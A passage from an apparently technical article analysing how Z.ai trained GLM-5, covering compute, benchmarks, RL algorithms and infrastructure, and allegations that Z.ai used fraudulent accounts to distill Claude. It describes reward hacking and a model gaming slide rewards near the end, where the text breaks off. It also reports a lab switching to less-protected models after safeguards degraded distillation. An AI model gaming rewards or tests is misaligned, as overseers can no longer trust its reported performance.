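The factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts it between 5 and 8 depending on the architecture, which would give 5.7 to 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5. The true value is probably in the upper part of this range because the rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens. Counting them adds up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of about 8.5 × 10²⁴. Almost half of these extra operations come from mid-training, although it has only 5% of the tokens. There would be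 fewer if Z.ai's software blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, as many training systems do.

### Better at code, worse at mathematics

Zeng and colleagues compared the base model with three others, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 26.6 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
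| BBH | General reasoning | 88.4 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 87.2 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 88.3 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 88.9 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 84.7 | – | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 82.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| EvalPlus | Short programs | 65.6 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench-Base | Programming problems | 24.6 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 34.4 |
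| GSM8K | School mathematics | 87.6 | 92.1 | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 62.6 | 70.2 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| CLUEWSC | Chinese pronouns | 82.7 | – | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 90.1 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 88.8 |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 78.6 | – | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 72.1 | 77.6 | 70.1 | 74.6 |

GLM-5 scores higher than GLM-4.5 on ten of the 14 tests, with the largest gain on EvalPlus. It has the highest scores of the four models on both programming tests and the lowest on both mathematics tests. Its drop on GSM8K amounts to about 140 fewer correct answers out of 1,319, far too many to be due to chance.

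Zeng and colleagues don't explain the drop. I think the training data is a more likely cause than the network's reduced depth. GLM-4.5's mid-training included synthetic step-by-step solutions to mathematics, science and competitive programming problems. Zeng and colleagues don't mention such a stage for GLM-5, and they removed synthetic text from the mathematics data in pre-training. If GLM-5 saw fewer worked solutions in the style of these tests, it would do worse on them without necessarily understanding less mathematics. The answer format could also matter, since the tests accept only exact matches and a base model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Z.ai has not published a comparison with and without the synthetic solutions, which would settle the question.

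The drop may also matter little in practice, because mathematics is one of the subjects that Z.ai trained with reinforcement learning afterward.

### What the technical report leaves out

The technical report doesn't give the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material in the 28.5 trillion tokens. It gives a size for only one part of the data, the 160 billion tokens of issues and pull requests. Without the proportions, other developers can't reproduce the model, even if they collect similar text and copy every filter.

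The report also doesn't list the training languages. The *GLM-5* model card has language tags only for English and Chinese, but the data almost certainly included others. GLM-4.5's training data included other languages, partly from the public dataset FineWeb-2, and Z.ai tested GLM-5 on translation from Chinese into seven languages, including Arabic and Korean. The report doesn't give a data cut-off date, so users can't use it to tell which recent events or software versions the model should know about.

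The number of chips, the length of the training run and its cost are missing too. Denain and Wu's method gives a rough estimate of the cost, assuming Nvidia H800 chips that reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the run would need 5.5 to 12.8 million chip-hours and cost $8 million to $38 million. At the middle of these ranges, it would cost about $18 million and take 70 days on 5,000 chips. Different chips or lower utilization could change these figures considerably.

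The final run is also a small part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu estimate that 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million research compute budget between mid-2024 and mid-2025 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Z.ai's budget is small compared with those of the leading American companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

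## Fine-tuning, reasoning RL and distillation

GLM-5's base model can continue the text of a bug report, but it won't reliably fix the bug. *GLM-5* (Zeng et al.) describes the five stages Z.ai used to turn the base model into an assistant.

| Stage | Tasks | What guides the training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Chat, reasoning, coding and agent work | Example answers and task records |
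| Reasoning RL | Mathematics, science, code, reasoning with tools | Whether the final result is right |
| Agentic RL | Software, terminal and search tasks | Tests and checked answers |
| General RL | Writing, questions, role-play, translation | Rules and reward models |
| Cross-stage distillation | Prompts from earlier stages | Earlier versions of the model |

### Learning from examples

The SFT data has three parts. General chat includes questions, writing, translation, role-play and long conversations. Here Z.ai aimed for more concise and logical answers than GLM-4.5's. The reasoning data consists of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The coding and agent data, which Z.ai expanded greatly, ranges from web pages and server code to agents that search the internet. Examples can be up to 202,752 tokens long, so a record of an agent's work can fill the model's whole context.

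For mathematics and science, Z.ai kept only problems that were hard for GLM-4.7. For logic, it wrote problems with checkable answers and used rejection sampling, in which a model produces several solutions and the developer discards the wrong ones. For coding, it ran agents in many working software environments and recorded the agents' actions.

Many of these records contain mistakes. Suppose an agent has to repair a flood-warning program that sends alerts an hour late. It edits the wrong file, sees the tests fail, undoes the edit and then corrects the time zone. Training on the whole record would make the wrong edit more likely, while deleting the edit would also delete the example of recovering from it. Z.ai keeps the mistake in the text but masks it, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss. A masked loss has this form:

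$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the wrong edit and 1 for the tokens the model should learn to write. The later tokens still attend to the wrong edit, so the model is trained to detect and undo it. The method depends on finding the mistakes correctly, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they did that.

### Three thinking modes

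Like other reasoning models, GLM-5 can write out its thinking before it answers. SFT taught it three ways of using this.

With interleaved thinking, the model thinks before every response and every tool call. The agent in the example would think again after the tests failed, before choosing its next command. Anthropic introduced this mode in Claude.

When the model works as a coding agent, preserved thinking keeps its thinking from all earlier turns in the conversation. If the agent worked out in its first turn that the server stores times in UTC, it can still read that reasoning in its tenth. The saved thinking uses up context, and fifty steps with 1,000 tokens of thinking each would take up a quarter of GLM-5's. But keeping it means the software doesn't have to recompute the KV cache entries for all later tokens, as it would if old thinking were deleted.

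Turn-level thinking lets the user switch thinking on or off for each turn. A developer could save time and money by switching it off to rename a variable, then switch it back on to find a bug.

### Rewards within a group

Reasoning RL uses a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

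$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. In the earlier verb question, three attempts earned 1 and one earned 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ 0.58, and the wrong answer gets −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. Training therefore pushes three times as hard against the wrong answer as toward each right one.

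Z.ai used groups of 32 attempts per problem. If only one attempt succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of 5.57 and each of the others gets −0.18, so the model learns mostly from the rare success. If all 32 fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Large groups help with hard problems because they make at least one success more likely. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but only a 34% chance in eight.

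### Clipping and IcePop

The advantage enters an objective that training maximizes, averaged over many problems:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \text{pop}(\rho_{i,t})\,\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

$G$ is the number of attempts and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. Dividing by $n_i$ gives each attempt the same total weight, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

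The ratio $r$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. If a token in a good attempt had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.64, or 1.28 times the original. If the attempt was bad, the objective stops rewarding decreases once the probability falls to 0.40, or 0.8 times the original. The upper limit of 0.28 is looser than the lower limit of 0.2. This gives unlikely tokens slightly more room to become likely and helps keep the attempts varied.

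Zeng and colleagues also write that they trained entirely on-policy, meaning the model learned only from attempts by its current version. If this is strictly true, $r$ equals 1 at every update and the limits never apply. They would matter only if Z.ai split a batch into several updates.

The other ratio, $\rho$, deals with a problem in the software. One program, the inference engine, generates the attempts quickly, and another, the training engine, computes the gradients. Even with the same weights, the two give slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently. Z.ai therefore adopted a technique called IcePop, which compares them for each token:

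$$\rho = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \text{pop}(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.45, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the token's weight is multiplied by 0.9. This corrects for the inference engine sampling the token slightly more often than the training engine would have. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.03, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the token is dropped from the update. Dropping tokens loses some information, but a few tokens with extreme ratios could otherwise dominate the gradient.

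The original IcePop also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. Z.ai removed this penalty to speed up learning. The model could then move further from its starting point, which probably made it easier to lose skills the current tasks didn't use.

### Why sparse attention made RL collapse

DSA, GLM-5's sparse attention, added another source of mismatch. In each layer, a top-k operator picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest indexer scores. The inference software SGLang uses a fast but non-deterministic top-k operator, which can return different results for the same scores. A common cause of this is that parallel threads fill the last places, and ties go to whichever thread finishes first.

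Z.ai found that with non-deterministic operators, the model's performance fell drastically after only a few RL steps. Its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, also dropped sharply. At very low entropy, the attempts in a group are nearly identical, so their rewards rarely differ and GRPO gets little signal from comparing them. Z.ai switched the training engine to PyTorch's standard torch.topk operator, which is slightly slower but deterministic. This brought large gains in RL.

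A small example shows how a changed selection corrupts the gradient. Suppose attention can read only two tokens of "The river burst its", and "river" ranks first while "The" and "burst" tie for second. During the attempt, the operator selects "river" and "burst", with attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model writes "banks" with a probability of 0.8. During training, the operator selects "river" and "The" instead. The weights are now 0.88 and 0.12, and the probability of "banks" falls to, say, 0.5.

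The token "burst" contributed to the rewarded attempt, but the gradient now adjusts how the layer processes "The", which had no influence on the choice. IcePop doesn't filter out the error, because 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 is within its limits. In GLM-5, this can happen in any of 78 layers, and a changed result in one layer alters the scores in the next. A mismatch can even occur within the training engine. If the engine discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them for the gradient, a non-deterministic operator may select different tokens the second time.

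Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem when the two engines choose different experts. The usual remedy, routing replay, records the experts chosen during the attempt and reuses them in training. For GLM-5, this takes about 600 bytes per token (75 layers with eight experts each). Recording the indexers' choices this way would take 639 KB per token (78 × 2,048 numbers at four bytes each). That is seven times the size of the token's KV cache entry, and the inference engine would have to send all of it to the training engine. Zeng and colleagues rejected this option as impractical.

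A deterministic operator uses fewer resources but gives a weaker guarantee. It always makes the same choice from the same scores, but the two engines can still compute slightly different scores and so select different tokens near the cutoff. The results suggest that these differences were small enough to tolerate.

Z.ai also froze the indexers' parameters during RL to save time and prevent unstable learning. The indexers' selections could still change, because RL kept changing the token vectors they receive from the rest of the model. But a frozen indexer can't learn to look for new kinds of information, so Z.ai relied on what the indexers had learned before RL.

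### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

The reasoning problems were split roughly equally among mathematics, science, code and tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model can use external tools. Z.ai took mathematics and science problems from public datasets and developed others with annotation companies. The code problems included competition tasks, mostly from the website Codeforces, and scientific tasks that Z.ai had reduced to the smallest program needed to solve them. For tool use, Z.ai reused the harder mathematics and science problems and added questions designed to require tools.

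Judge models or automatic evaluation systems graded each attempt as right or wrong. Z.ai reports steady gains in all four subjects, though mixing them could have improved one while weakening another.

For mathematics and science, Z.ai selected problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve. GRPO learns from differences in reward, and a problem that the model always solves produces none. Neither does a problem with a wrong answer key or missing information, which no model can solve except by luck. If a stronger model solves a problem, the problem is probably sound.

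Next, agentic RL extended training from single problems to long tasks in software, terminals and web search. The model attempted tasks on one set of chips while its weights were updated on another.

### General RL

Z.ai defined three goals for general RL. The first, foundational correctness, means following instructions, reasoning logically, getting facts right and writing fluently. Z.ai treats it as a precondition for the other two, since a polished answer with wrong facts can mislead people. The second, emotional intelligence, means empathy, insight and a natural style. The third, task-specific quality, covers what makes a response good for a particular task, such as translation or role-play.

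Z.ai combined three kinds of reward because each has a different weakness. Rule-based rewards are precise, but they work only for what a program can check, such as whether a summary has fewer than 100 words. Outcome reward models, which score a finished answer, are efficient and consistent, but the model being trained can learn to exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking. For instance, if a reward model gives long answers slightly higher scores, RL may teach the model to pad its answers. Generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation or give a score, are harder to exploit, but their judgments vary more.

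That variation matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a judge scores two similarly good answers at 6.9 and 7.1, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 2 and 10. Random differences between good answers can therefore affect training as much as real differences in quality. Larger groups and steadier reward signals reduce this problem but don't remove it. Zeng and colleagues don't say how much weight they gave each kind of reward.

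Z.ai also added answers by human experts as examples of style and quality. It observed that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. It is unclear whether GLM-5 was trained directly on the experts' answers or the reward models used them for comparison.

### Recovering skills from earlier versions

To recover skills that had faded during the RL stages, Z.ai ended with on-policy cross-stage distillation. The final versions of the model from earlier stages serve as teachers, and the current model, the student, answers prompts from the teachers' own training sets. For every token that the student writes, the teacher computes the probability that it would have given that token. The training objective is the same as in reasoning RL, with a different advantage:

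$$\hat{A}_t = \text{sg}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the advantage as a fixed number. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39, and the token becomes less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. The advantage averaged over the student's possible next tokens equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so training brings the two closer together.

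The student writes its own text, so it gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. If it imitated text written by the teacher, as in SFT, it would train only on situations that the teacher gets into.

Distillation needs only one attempt per prompt. In ordinary GRPO, a single reward of 1 could mean that the attempt was unusually good or that the problem was easy, so GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Distillation uses the teacher as the standard of comparison instead, and does so for every token rather than once per answer. Z.ai set the group size to 1 and the batch size to 1,024. Reasoning RL used a batch size of 32 with groups of 32. If that batch size counts problems, both stages processed 1,024 attempts per batch, but distillation covered 32 times as many prompts.

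The mismatch between the two engines affects this stage too, because the teacher's probabilities come from the inference engine and the student's from the training engine. Even if teacher and student were identical, probabilities of 0.50 from the inference engine and 0.45 from the training engine would give an advantage of 0.11 instead of zero. Z.ai plans to move the teachers to the training engine.

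Zeng and colleagues say the stage recovers skills from SFT, reasoning RL and general RL. They don't list agentic RL, so it is unclear whether a version of the model from that stage also served as a teacher.

### Did Z.ai train on its rivals' answers?

Distillation can also mean training on the output of another company's model. Z.ai used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to filter reasoning problems, which required knowing only whether either model could solve a problem. GLM-5 then learned from its own attempts. Zeng and colleagues call these models "teacher models" but describe using them only for filtering. They don't name the models that wrote the synthetic examples for SFT, so the technical report doesn't rule out distillation from other companies' models.

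The detailed accusations against Z.ai concern a later period. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published 12 days after GLM-5's release, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Z.ai, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but said these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

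In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Z.ai over 17 days in June and July, compared with over 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. According to Anthropic, Z.ai rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, then had Claude clean up the text for training GLM models. Z.ai also allegedly used Claude to grade its models' answers, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests.

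The same month, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named Z.ai and five other Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to CyberInsider, the agencies allege that Z.ai used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for distillation and had collected billions of tokens by mid-year. China's commerce ministry responded that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

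Anthropic is well placed to detect such campaigns because it can see the accounts and requests on its own service. But it competes with Z.ai, and outsiders can't check the attribution from the details it published. Even if the accusations are accurate, they are not evidence about how Z.ai trained GLM-5, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both came out after it. Any distilled data is more likely to have gone into later models such as GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so any distilled data new to it would have been added after pre-training. The February accusations didn't name Z.ai, but this is only weak evidence that it hadn't distilled Claude earlier, since Anthropic may have missed it.

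Safeguards seem to have made distillation harder. Anthropic reports that before GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai tried to distill Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards degraded the results. Z.ai's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which they considered less protected. Anthropic also made Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing it in full, so that captured answers would be less useful for training.

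Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that Reuters reported in November 2026 that Moonshot had started to distill Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Constantin also notes that GLM-5.5 is running late. Insiders point to the new US chip limits, rather than blocked distillation, as the cause of the delay.

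## Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks

Some agent tasks take far longer than others. One attempt may fix a bug in five commands, while another runs a slow test suite fifty times and still fails. In synchronized RL, training starts only when every attempt in the batch has finished, so most of the chips wait for the slowest attempt. According to the repository of slime, Z.ai's open-source RL framework, this kind of uneven generation typically takes over 90% of RL training time.

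Suppose a group of chips runs four attempts at once, and they take 10, 15, 20 and 75 minutes. With synchronized training, the three slots that finish first sit idle until the fourth is done. The slots work for 120 of 300 slot-minutes, or 40% of the time.

With asynchronous training, a slot starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes the last one. If the new attempts take 15 minutes on average, the three fast slots finish 15 attempts in the 75 minutes, for a total of 16 instead of four. This total assumes that no other attempt is slow. If one attempt in four took 75 minutes, the slots would finish about ten in that time, still 2.5 times the original four.

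However, the model changes while the slow attempt is running. Training receives three full batches of four attempts before the slow one ends, so it may have updated the model three times by then. The early part of the slow attempt then comes from an outdated version of the model, and learning from outdated attempts can make training unstable.

### Separate chips for generation and training

slime connects two existing programs. SGLang generates the attempts, Megatron updates the model, and a data buffer passes the attempts from one to the other. LMSYS's *slime* (2025), a blog post introducing the framework, explains that a single setting determines whether the two programs share chips or use separate ones.

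Z.ai had asynchronous training before GLM-5. *GLM-4.5* describes a synchronized mode on shared chips and an asynchronous mode on separate ones. The technical report *GLM-5* calls its asynchronous infrastructure new in the introduction but later states that the model makes full use of the slime framework rather than adding new system components. The changes were probably mostly in scale and algorithms.

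The generation chips continuously produce attempts at GLM-5's agent tasks. When enough have accumulated, slime sends a batch to the training chips. After a fixed number of updates, the training chips send the new weights back. Each transfer is large (744 GB at 8 bits per parameter), but less frequent transfers would leave the generation chips using older versions of the model. Zeng and colleagues don't say how many attempts trigger a batch or how many updates occur between transfers.

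Z.ai also resets the optimizer after each transfer. Zeng and colleagues reason that attempts from a changed model amount to a different optimization problem. Without the reset, the optimizer's running average of gradients would still reflect attempts by an older model. But the reset also removes the smoothing that the average provides, so the first updates after each transfer are probably noisier.

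A central program, the Multi-Task Rollout Orchestrator, manages the different kinds of task. Each kind runs as a separate service with its own tools and way of computing rewards. The orchestrator controls how many attempts each service makes and how fast, and converts every attempt into the same message format. It supports over 1,000 attempts at once. Engineers can add a new kind of task without changing the training code.

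The current version of slime can run generation and training on chips from different vendors, passing the weights through shared storage.

### Speeding up the slowest attempts

Slow attempts are still a problem in asynchronous training, because GLM-5's agent RL compares several attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does. A group is not ready until its slowest attempt has finished, and the other attempts become outdated in the meantime. Z.ai therefore worked to make the slowest attempts finish sooner, even where this did not increase total tokens per second.

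The first measure was to provide enough memory that new requests didn't have to wait for cache space. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one copy of the model runs on 64 accelerators in eight servers. Different accelerators handle different conversations, which avoids duplicate caches.

Z.ai also generated attempts in FP8, which takes less time per token than a 16-bit format. Multi-token prediction speeds up generation too, especially when only a few slow attempts are still running. However, FP8's lower precision can widen the gap between the probabilities that the generation and training software compute.

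Separate servers handle prefill and decoding, so agents can keep writing while another agent's input is processed. If the same server did both, reading a 30,000-token test log for one agent could hold up all the others writing code one token at a time.

Cache-aware routing sends every request from one attempt to the same group of chips, where the cache already holds the earlier conversation. The router chooses the group by applying consistent hashing to the attempt's ID, and it occasionally rebalances the load. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model has to process only 100,000 tokens in all, compared with 2.55 million if every request went to a group without the cache.

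Servers also fail during long training runs. According to slime's *Fault Tolerance* documentation page, a heartbeat check contacts each generation server every 10 seconds by default and allows 5 seconds for a reply. If a server doesn't reply, slime stops it and restarts it with the current weights after the round. For GLM-5, the system also removed failed servers from the router, so that retries went to healthy ones.

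### Recording the exact tokens

Agent software usually exchanges text with a model, while RL needs the probability of every token the model wrote. If the training software converts the text back into tokens, it may get different ones. Suppose the model writes "floodgate" as two tokens, "flood" and "gate", but the tokenizer turns the same text into a single token. The generation software has stored two probabilities, but the training software has only one token to match them with. Every later probability can then be matched with the wrong token.

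Z.ai avoids this with token-in-token-out. A gateway between the agents and the model records the ID of every token as the model generates it, and training uses these records directly. The agent software can keep working with text. Zeng and colleagues call the approach critical for asynchronous training but publish no comparison with training on re-tokenized text.

The argument for token-in-token-out is strong even without a comparison, because training on tokens the model didn't choose is an error. OpenRLHF's *Design Paradigm* also lists it among that framework's core principles. For agent code that can only handle text, slime has a cache that stores the original tokens and probabilities and looks them up by their text.

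### When one attempt spans several versions

In agent RL, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, without the division by the standard deviation that Z.ai used in reasoning RL. Only tokens that the model wrote count toward the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict test logs or web pages. (The first objective that Zeng and colleagues print for this stage only averages the differences from the mean, which always gives zero. The token probabilities appear in a later formula.)

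Reasoning RL uses IcePop to correct for the mismatch between the inference and training programs, and corrects separately for changes in the weights. Both corrections require the old weights in the training software. When an attempt spans several versions of the 744-billion-parameter model, Z.ai would have to keep them all.

It therefore uses a single ratio, the token's current probability in the training software divided by the probability that the generation software recorded:

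$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t)}, \qquad f(r_t) = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < r_t < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then maximizes the average over all tokens of:

$$f(r_t)\,\hat{A}_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Z.ai calls this direct double-sided importance sampling. "Double-sided" means that a token is masked out of the update if its probability has risen or fallen too far.

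Zeng and colleagues don't give the limits for GLM-5. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used the same formula for a smaller coding agent with $\epsilon_\ell = 0.8$ and $\epsilon_h = 3$, which keeps ratios between 0.2 and 4. The two lead researchers did this work as interns at Z.ai. With those limits, three tokens would be treated as follows:

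| Probability when generated | Current probability | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | Kept, with a weight of 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | Masked |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Masked |

Ordinary clipping would still let the third token affect the update if the attempt was good, because it then limits only increases in probability. The right limits seem to depend on the task. For mathematics with tools, Hou and colleagues kept tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6, which would include the second token.

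With a single ratio, two errors can cancel out. Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.10, while the training software would have given it 0.04 with the same weights. IcePop would drop the token, because 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4 is below its limit of 0.5. But if later updates raise the training probability to 0.10, the single ratio is 1 and the token passes.

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* that the two effects need separate limits, because mismatched software calls for a strict limit in both directions, while too strict a limit on changes between versions slows learning. They write that slime does not resolve this problem.

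Experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, suggest that the choice of reference version can matter a lot. On the in-store tasks of VitaBench, which tests agents on everyday service tasks, the model scored 34.6 when trained with exact copies of the old versions and 18.3 when trained with whichever later version was available. Using a running average of recent versions brought the score to 33.4 and added 34 seconds of processing time, compared with 150 seconds for the exact copies.

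Guan and colleagues didn't test Z.ai's method, so their results don't show that it works badly. The results do suggest that keeping old versions is possible but demanding, at least if attempts fall no more than three versions behind, as in their experiments. For GLM-5, each extra copy would take about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

### Removing outdated and crashed attempts

Besides masking individual tokens, Z.ai discards whole attempts that are too outdated. It records which versions of the model produced each attempt and drops the attempt if the oldest version is more than a set number of updates behind the current one. In the four-slot example, the 75-minute attempt began three updates before it finished, so it would be discarded under a limit of two.

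This rule probably removes long attempts more often than short ones, and long attempts often come from the hardest tasks, so a strict limit could shift training toward easier tasks. Zeng and colleagues don't report the limit or the share of attempts they discarded.

Z.ai also excludes attempts that fail because the test environment crashed, since these failures don't reflect the quality of the agent's work. If more than half of the attempts in a group are valid, Z.ai repeats some of them to replace the excluded ones. Otherwise, it drops the group. In a group of eight with three crashes, three of the five valid attempts would count twice. With four crashes, Z.ai would drop the group.

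### What has been tested

Of the choices described so far, only double-sided importance sampling has a published ablation, a comparison of training with and without it. Hou and colleagues ran it five months after GLM-5's release, again on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, while GRPO with double-sided masking stayed stable. The first four tests in the table are math problems solved with a Python tool, and the last is bug fixing.

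| | GRPO | GRPO with masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The scores for ordinary GRPO come from shortly before it collapsed, so part of the gap reflects its shorter training, though being able to train longer is itself a real advantage of masking. Hou and colleagues introduced the single ratio and masking on both sides at the same time, so the test doesn't show which one produced the gain. It also doesn't show that the method works equally well for a model 25 times as large.

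SAO, in the last column, drops groups altogether. The model makes one attempt per problem, and the attempt's reward is compared with a prediction from a second model, the critic. Finished attempts no longer have to wait for slower ones. Z.ai used SAO for GLM-5.2. The critic needs a lot of training before its predictions are useful, and *Li²SAO* (2026) proposes using group comparisons to get it started.

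Z.ai writes in its repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, that slime "substantially improves training throughput and efficiency" but gives no figure for GLM-5. As an indication of the possible gain, *Relax* (2026), a paper on a system built on slime, cites speedups for two other asynchronous systems, of up to 2.77 times for AReaL and 1.59 times on average for AsyncFlow. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai reports that further improvements raised its RL throughput by a factor of more than 2.3, according to SemiAnalysis's page *GLM-5.2*.

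Zeng and colleagues publish no ablations for the optimizer reset, the removal of outdated attempts, the padding of incomplete groups or any of the measures against slow attempts. Most of these choices are sensible, and the routing and the separate prefill servers have a clear rationale. The optimizer reset is the least certain to help because it also has an obvious drawback.

### Software, terminal and search tasks

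RL also needs a large supply of tasks that software can grade. For programming, Z.ai started from real GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them. An automated pipeline based on the RepoLaunch tool installed each project, worked out how to run its tests and used a language model to write code that reads the results. The pipeline produced over 10,000 working environments from thousands of repositories in Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby.

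Two kinds of tests grade each attempt. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. For example, if a flood-warning program sends alerts an hour late, a fail-to-pass test would check the time of an alert. Pass-to-pass tests check features that already worked, such as the list of recipients, so the agent can't earn the reward by fixing the bug but breaking something else.

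Z.ai also created thousands of terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands. A language model drafted ideas based on real tasks, and an agent turned the ideas into full tasks with tests. Another agent revised these tasks and looked for shortcuts that would let an agent pass the tests without doing the work. More than 90% of the software environments built correctly.

Other terminal tasks came from web pages about code. A coding agent wrote a task from each page, ran a validation script on it and revised the task until it passed. This is cheap and easy to scale, but passing the script doesn't prove that the tests measure what the instructions require. If the agent misunderstood a page, it could make the same mistake in both the instructions and the tests.

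For search tasks, Z.ai collected over two million web pages that an early search agent had found. A language model extracted people, places and other entities from the pages and linked them in a graph. Z.ai then picked less common entities, followed several links from each and turned the connections into a question. A question might ask for the birthplace of the engineer who designed a dam on a particular river, without naming the engineer or the dam.

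Zeng and colleagues filtered the questions in three steps:

1. A model without tools tried each question eight times, and they removed the question if it was right even once. This also catches many lucky guesses. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of removal.
2. They removed questions that an early search agent could solve in a few steps.
3. A verification agent checked both the official answer and the answers that the search agent had found, and rejected questions with wrong labels, inconsistent evidence or more than one valid answer.

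Zeng and colleagues found that the finished model's accuracy drops substantially when a search exceeds about 100,000 tokens of context. They therefore kept only the five most recent tool results and replaced older ones with a short note. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this raised GLM-5's score from 55.3% to 62.0% without further training.

### How the model gamed the slide rewards

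Presentation slides are harder to grade than code because no test can show that a slide looks good. Z.ai used a three-level reward to train a specialized model to write slides as HTML. The model's best output later became training data.

| Level | What it checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | The HTML as written | Fonts, colors, spacing, invented or duplicate images |
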